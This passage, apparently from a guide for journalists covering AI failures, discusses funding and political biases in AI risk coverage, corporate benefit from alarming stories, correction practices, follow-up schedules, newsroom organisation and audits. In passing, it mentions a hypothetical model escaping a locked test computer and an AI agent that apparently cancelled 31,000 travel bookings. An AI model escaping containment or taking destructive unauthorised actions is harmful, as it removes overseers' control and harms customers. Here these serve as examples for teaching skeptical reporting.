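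Other funders see the risks differently. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, is giving nine reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's effects. The center accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, while some of Tarbell's donors regard extinction as a serious danger. A newsroom that takes money from both organizations would depend less on either view. It should also keep fellows off stories about their own funders, or at least have an editor with no connection to the funder check those stories.

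### Political leaning

Political pressure can shape coverage even when nobody calls or pays the newsroom. Reporters and editors learn which failures their audience cares about and look for similar ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured the result in English-language news from six countries.

The researchers collected articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to list the harms and dangers that each one described. The model then sorted these into seven categories of risk, and its results closely matched the researchers' own classification of a sample. The final set contained 36,793 descriptions from 12,385 articles.

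Coverage differed between countries. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones. The researchers suggest that national history explains some of these differences, but they did not test this.

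They sorted 69 US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The outlets differed most on discrimination and toxic content, followed by malicious use.

| Risk | Share of articles in left-leaning outlets | Share of articles in right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
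| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets covered discrimination (the first row), but they wrote about different victims. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition system wrongly linked her to a carjacking. Right-leaning outlets covered Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of America's founders as people of colour, and complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives.

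Woodruff's arrest and Gemini's pictures were both real failures. A reader who followed only one group of outlets might have missed one of them, much as a newsroom misses a failure that falls outside its beats. A reporter can find such stories by regularly reading outlets whose politics she dislikes, though she still has to check what they report. Before publishing, she can ask whether her newspaper would run the story with the same headline if the victim belonged to the other political side.

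The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because many were behind paywalls. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the roughly 7,900 American articles. The counts measure which risks outlets chose to cover, not whether the outlets described them accurately.

### When alarm helps the company

These pressures are harder to allow for because an AI company can also benefit from a frightening story, which makes its product sound powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated text, and withheld the full version, saying it feared misuse. Many news organisations reported that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its fear may have been sincere, but the announcement also brought worldwide attention to a model that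 outsiders could not fully test.

| Who | How a milder story could help them | How a more alarming story could help them |
|---|---|---|
| The system's developer | Fewer lawsuits and lost customers | Investors and buyers think the system is powerful |
| A rival developer | No new rules for the whole industry | Customers switch to its product |
| A publisher | Its licensing partner stays happy | More readers, or a stronger position in a lawsuit |
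| A group that campaigns on AI risks | Developers keep talking to it | More donations and support for new laws |
| A politician | Less pressure to regulate | A reason to act, or an opponent to blame |

News organisations have their own reasons to favour alarming stories. Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025*, observed that negative stories about AI draw most of the attention. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI was more cautionary than coverage elsewhere, but the difference was much smaller after adjusting for how negative the articles were. North American coverage of other subjects was also more negative. The gloomy tone of an American article about AI may therefore reflect how American journalists usually write more than anything AI has done.

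An admission of fault is weaker evidence when, unlike Citigroup's in 2022, it does the company little harm. If a developer announces that its unreleased model has broken out of a locked test computer, the news could even attract customers. The reporter should ask for something that would be awkward to provide if the story were exaggerated, such as the full transcript, the instructions the model received, or permission for an outside tester to repeat the experiment. She should ask the same of a campaign group that sends her an alarming screenshot. If either refuses, she can report what it claims, what it could gain from the claim, and what it would not provide.

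## Following up, correcting and organising the newsroom

A company that refuses to show a reporter its transcripts may have to give them to a court a year later. By then the reporter is usually working on something else, and her original story is still online even if it was wrong. Some news organisations later revised their early stories about a laboratory leak in Wuhan, but in very different ways.

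### How the laboratory leak stories changed

On February 17, 2020, *The Washington Post* published an article headlined "Tom Cotton keeps repeating a coronavirus conspiracy theory that was already debunked". Cotton, a Republican senator, had suggested that the virus might have come from the Wuhan laboratory. Fifteen months later the newspaper put a correction at the top and, as Fox News' *Media top headlines June 1* reported, changed "conspiracy theory that was already debunked" to "fringe theory that scientists have disputed".

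| Outlet | Published | Changed | What it changed | What readers could still see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *USA Today* | March 21, 2020 | April 21, 2020 | Its rating, from "False" to "Partly False" | A correction note and the new text |
| PolitiFact | September 16, 2020 | May 17, 2021 | It withdrew its rating, "Pants on Fire" | The whole original, under an editor's note |
| *Vox* | March 2020 | May 2021 | It added an editor's note | The article and the note |
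| *The Washington Post* | February 17, 2020 | May 28, 2021 | The headline and two terms | A correction that named both terms |
| *The New York Times* | February 18, 2020 | Not by May 29, 2021 | Nothing | The original |

*USA Today* was by far the quickest to revise its article. The new version still called the idea of an engineered virus untrue, but accepted that a virus could have escaped through a safety lapse. The *Post* and *Vox* could have drawn the same distinction that spring, because it didn't depend on any new finding about the virus. They seem to have reread their articles only when the subject became respectable in May 2021. *USA Today* was less open than the other two about what it had got wrong. Its note mentioned only "updated reporting", and iMediaEthics had to recover the old wording from the Internet Archive for its article *USA Today changes 'did coronavirus begin in a laboratory?'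 fact check*.

PolitiFact had checked a stronger claim, that somebody had made the virus in a laboratory. Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, gave this claim the site's worst rating but also wrote that the evidence did not rule out an accident. PolitiFact later withdrew the rating because more scientists now disputed its sources' view that nobody could have manipulated the virus. It called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute" and kept the full original article online, with "debunked" still in the headline. This is the most useful of the corrections because readers can compare the two judgements and see which version of the leak theory each one concerns.

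The *Post* and *Vox* gave different reasons for their changes. According to the Washington Examiner's *How media shifted on COVID lab leak theory*, *Vox* wrote that "scientific consensus has shifted". That wording implies that its article was right when it was published. In the correction that Fox News quoted, the *Post* said it had removed "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" because nobody had established where the virus came from, in 2020 or since.

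The *Post*'s reason fits the evidence better. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist who thought a leak plausible, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that most of the evidence had been available for 15 months. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who was wary of the revived theory, complained in CJR that the media were presenting "old speculation as new information".

But the *Post*'s correction was incomplete. The original article quoted Ebright but, he said, left out his statements supporting a possible leak. The correction did not mention this. The new headline also called the theory "fringe", although in the month the article appeared, several leading scientists privately thought a leak quite possible.

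### Whether corrections reach the readers

Amending an article and informing the people who read it are separate tasks. *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (2026) points out that most research concerns informing readers, and measures how audiences respond to a correction rather than whether the original author ever made one.

Newspapers often leave their errors uncorrected. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent questionnaires to the main sources of 3,600 articles in American newspapers, and the roughly 70% who replied identified 2,615 factual errors. According to the Wilson Quarterly, no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles, and only four of the 130 sources who asked for a correction got one. Some of the other 126 may have been wrong about what counts as an error, but probably not all of them. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected*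 (2007) reports that Maier accepted that no newspaper could catch every mistake.

Corrections work well on people who see them. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed nearly 2,900 Americans a simulated Twitter feed. It included a report, since retracted, by the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a Canadian who had supposedly become an executioner for the Islamic State group. Some participants then saw the CBC retract the report, some saw a critic question it, and others saw both or neither. Of those who saw neither, 63.3% thought the claim accurate, compared with 53.2% of those who saw only the critic and 19.0% of those who saw only the retraction.

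Trust in the CBC fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, so an editor who avoids a retraction to protect the newspaper's reputation is avoiding a small loss of trust. The comparison with the critic is not quite fair, because the CBC admitted that the reporting was unreliable, while the critic only asked questions.

In real life, most people don't see the retraction. Freitag and colleagues first asked 253 other people about the *New York Times* podcast that had made the same mistake, and only six could name the newspaper and the subject of its retraction. Many of the 253 may never have heard of the podcast, so this doesn't show how many of its listeners missed the retraction. In a survey by the American Press Institute and Twitter, 59% of users who had learned that a tweet was untrue said they found out from another news source, and 43% from a later tweet by the original source. These figures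 exclude people who never found out.

Corrections also tend to come after public attention has faded. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2021), in *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, tracked online mentions of 3,851 retracted scientific papers and found that 93.6% had none in the month before retraction. *Retraction Models and Data* (2026), however, found that highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction and that their retractions drew more attention. Even so, *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* found that popular papers get much more attention than their retraction notices.

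A false alarm from 2004 shows how a correction gets lost. University College London issued a press release titled "Knowledge may be hazardous to web consumers' health" about a review of studies. The review had concluded that people who used computers to learn about their chronic illnesses often ended up in worse health. Rada's *A Case Study of a Retracted Systematic Review* found 15 press reports on it. The researchers retracted the review within 13 days because of an error.

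They told journalists who were still writing about it, but Eysenbach (2005), in *Is Cybermedicine Killing You?*, argued that they should also have contacted those who had already published. Most outlets never ran a retraction. Finer (2005) noted in a reply that one Swedish daily published its retraction seven weeks after the original article, in a smaller, less prominent item.

Eysenbach and Kummervold's original editorial, *Is Cybermedicine Killing You?*, proposed giving a retraction the same prominence as the story it corrects. That is fair, but a front-page correction a year later mostly reaches people who never saw the mistake. It makes more sense to publish the correction where the story appeared, such as in the same newsletter, on the same social media account and at the top of the same web page. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) similarly advises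 putting corrections where social media users will notice them.

When a newsroom corrects a story about AI, it should also write to the outlets that copied the story and to the AI incident databases. A false alarm will stay in a database compiled from news reports until someone tells its editors.

### When to go back to a story

Journalists often lose interest in a story before anyone knows whether it was right. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined coverage of research that linked risk factors to diseases. Newspapers published 234 articles about 35 initial findings that later evidence did not confirm. Only four articles covered a later study that found no link and mentioned that it refuted the earlier claim.

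Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center sees the same habit in AI coverage. She told a conference in March 2026 that reporters report announcements but seldom check whether the claims came true, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). On the same panel, Bloomberg climate reporter Akshat Rathi gave the example of technology companies that promised net zero emissions by 2030 and have since stepped back from those commitments. Reporters can check an AI company's promise to fix a fault just as easily. Replit's chief executive promised in July 2025 to separate test databases from live ones, and a reporter could ask a few customers whether he did.

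For the travel company whose AI agent appeared to cancel 31,000 bookings, a follow-up schedule could look like this:

| When | What to check | What would justify a new story |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly for the first month | The company's account, compared with its first statement | A different cause, a different number of customers or an admission of fault |
| Day 3 and day 15 | Whether the company filed an incident report, if a law requires one | A missed deadline, or a claim that the event was not serious |
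| Monthly | Court filings that name the company or the model's developer | A log, an email or sworn testimony that bears on the cause |
| Every three months | The regulator's investigation | A finding, a fine or a decision to close the case |
| After six months and a year | Whether outsiders have reproduced the fault | A successful replication, or a careful attempt that failed |
| After a year | The changes the company promised | A promise it has not kept, or a second failure |

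These intervals are a matter of judgement. Official explanations can take a long time and then change, as they did after the flash crash, so the schedule should be in the desk's shared diary. If it is only in the reporter's own calendar, the desk loses it when she changes jobs.

A newsroom needs a new story when it learns something that would have changed the old one, such as the cause, the number of people harmed, who was responsible or whether the event was an incident. A lawsuit alone is weaker grounds, because a complaint contains one side's allegations. A story about a lawsuit should say so, and the newsroom should follow up when a judge or jury has decided. An anniversary or a new quotation from a longtime critic doesn't justify a new story.

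The rule has to apply to dull results too. If the travel company's logs show that a database fault, rather than the agent, cancelled the bookings, readers of the first story need to know that. Few editors would be eager to run that follow-up, which is a good reason to decide on it in advance.

### Where to put the AI reporters

Until recently, many newsrooms had hardly anyone to keep that diary. Cade Metz told The Objective that he was "essentially the only reporter covering this stuff" at *The New York Times* when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 (*Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?*). By October 2026, the American broadcaster NPR had a whole team covering AI. *For reporters covering AI* (Sánchez, Rose and colleagues, 2026) is a radio item about how the team keeps up.

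A newsroom that adds reporters still has to decide where in the organisation to place them. Metz compares AI to the internet in the 1990s, which "suddenly becomes part of everyone's beat". If he is right, no single desk can cover it. Rathi told the Reuters Institute conference that Bloomberg's climate coverage improved when its climate reporters began working with desks across the newsroom instead of only on their own stories. He recommended the same for AI.

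An editor can set up a separate AI desk, place AI reporters on other desks, or appoint one adviser for everyone to consult. No study seems to have compared these options, so the judgements in the following table are based on how beats work.

| Arrangement | Failure it is likeliest to miss | False alarm it is likeliest to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AI desk | A fault at an ordinary institution that bought an AI system | A laboratory's test finding described as an incident |
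| AI reporters on other desks | One fault that appears in several fields at once | An ordinary software fault blamed on AI |
| Shared adviser | Anything that colleagues don't think to ask about | A story that runs before the adviser has read it |

A separate AI desk is best at reading technical reports and noticing that a new model behaves differently from the last one. But its regular sources work at AI companies and research groups, and they won't call when a county's new software stops payments to disabled residents.

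A reporter on the health or education desk is more likely to meet the people affected but will have trouble seeing a pattern outside her field. Suppose a hospital, a school district and a bank all use the same AI model, and after an update it starts to ignore the last line of long documents. Three reporters might each hear of one odd mistake, and none would have a story. A shared file of complaints would reveal the pattern if somebody read it every week.

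An adviser costs the least and can prevent mistakes in far more stories than one reporter could write, much as the medical reporters kept weak stories out of the paper. But an adviser who waits for questions cannot find failures. Stories may also be held up waiting for the adviser, and on a busy evening an editor will be tempted to publish without asking.

A large newsroom can combine these approaches by setting up a small AI desk whose members each spend part of the week with another desk. A small newsroom could share an adviser with sister papers and ask its health, education and local reporters to log every complaint about software. Specialists have a measured advantage in medical reporting, which suggests that the adviser should be someone with a continuing beat.

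Reporters also disagree about where to work. Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI for *The Atlantic*, told The Objective that more technology reporters should live in San Francisco, because "you wouldn't cover the White House from San Francisco". Metz would rather see reporters travel to Toronto, Europe and China, where people see the technology differently. Living in San Francisco would help a reporter learn early what a company is building, but it would also surround her with people who work there. The same article cites a study of three American newspapers, which found that coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. For covering failures, a reporter near the users is probably more valuable than another one near the developers.

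### Training and outside experts

A newsroom that can't hire an AI reporter can train the staff it has. The Pulitzer Center runs the AI Spotlight Series, with tracks for reporters and a 90-minute online class for editors, limited to 25 to 30 people. The editors' syllabus sets aside 20 minutes for the history of AI and how the technology works, 35 for what makes a good AI story, and 25 for practical tools, including a checklist of red flags and ways to test a reporter's pitch. The categories of story include AI failures, lawsuits, audits and claimed breakthroughs. The center lets anyone adapt the curriculum for free.

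Twenty minutes is too little to teach an editor to judge a technical claim, but it may be enough to teach her to ask what kind of system "AI" refers to in a draft. Kao says many articles never explain this. Rathi's warning sign, an AI story that quotes no expert, is even easier to apply because an editor needs no training to notice it.

In October 2026, The Open Notebook, a nonprofit publication for science journalists, published the guide *AI is Changing Science*. In it, Cutts (2026) advises reporters to learn the strengths and weaknesses of the different technologies called AI, and to work out when a scientist's use of AI is noteworthy. Cutts also encourages them to rely on what they already know, because reporters who know their beat well can see through more of the hype. That supports assigning some AI stories to reporters who know the scientific field involved. A biology reporter may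 be better than an AI reporter at judging whether an AI system's "discovery" would surprise a biologist.

Science media centres send reporters comments from scientists when a story breaks. The first opened in London in 2002, and several other countries now have one. A generalist who knows nobody in the field is much better off using a centre than ringing the company's press office. But the centre chooses which scientists to ask, and many newspapers may print the same person's comment. In February 2020, a centre would probably have passed on the confident answers that virologists were giving reporters directly.

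Nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of this improves coverage of AI failures. Attendance figures and participants' satisfaction would not be enough, because editors who sign up for a class on AI probably handle the subject more carefully already. A proper test is fairly easy when a class has more applicants than places. If 60 editors apply for 30 places, the organisers could draw names at random. A year later, reviewers who don't know who attended could check both groups' AI stories for exaggerated causes, missing totals and test findings described as incidents.

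### Auditing a year of stories

A newsroom can check how accurate its coverage has been by comparing its old stories with what officials later established. In medicine, Dumas-Mallet and colleagues compared 156 studies that newspapers had covered with later analyses that pooled all the evidence, which confirmed 76 of the studies (48.7%). The researchers assessed the studies rather than the reporting, but a newsroom can apply the same method to its own stories.

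The editor should wait at least a year before auditing coverage, because official findings take time. Suppose a newspaper audits its 2025 coverage at the end of 2026. One person lists every AI failure the newspaper reported in 2025 before any official had ruled on it. A second person, without looking at the archive, lists the failures from 2025 in the newspaper's area that regulators, courts or official inquiries have since confirmed. They then compare the lists.

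| | Number |
|---|---|
| **Failures the newspaper reported** | **40** |
| Officials later confirmed them | 18 |
| Officials later contradicted them | 6 |
| No official finding yet | 16 |
| **Failures that officials confirmed** | **30** |
| The newspaper reported them first | 18 |
| The newspaper reported them only after the official finding | 5 |
| The newspaper never reported them | 7 |

The newspaper missed 12 of the 30 confirmed failures, or 40%, if late stories count as missed. Of the 24 stories that officials have settled, six were false alarms, or 25%. That share could fall to 15% if all 16 open cases prove true, or rise to 55% if all prove false. The newspaper should report this range and check the open cases again the following year.

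The audit also needs a rule for stories that were partly right. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues did not count a study as confirmed if its effect was more than twice what the later analysis found. A newsroom could apply the same limit to numbers of victims. Articles that reported nearly three times the actual number of people whose data Cambridge Analytica had obtained would then fail.

Officials can be wrong too. If *Computer Weekly* had audited its 2009 article about Horizon a year later, the court rulings of the time would have made it look like a false alarm. Auditors should note what evidence the official examined, and leave a case open if the official relied only on the company's word. They should also record whether the newspaper's wording fitted the evidence it had when it published, because a poorly supported claim can still turn out to be true.

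The newspaper will probably learn more from the 12 missed failures than from the percentages. The editor can search the newsroom's inbox for tips about each one. If people sent tips about five of them, the newspaper failed to act on those tips and needs a shared file or a better adviser. If nobody sent tips about the other seven, it needs reporters who search court filings and trade magazines. If most of those seven happened in schools and benefit offices, the AI reporters may be assigned to the wrong desks.

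One year has too few cases to rank reporters. With 24 settled cases, a measured false alarm rate of 25% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 45%. Comparing several years is more informative, provided the editor looks at missed failures and false alarms together. If missed failures fall from 12 to 6 while false alarms rise from 6 to 20, the newspaper is probably just believing more of its tips. The six false alarms from 2025 are still online and need corrections.
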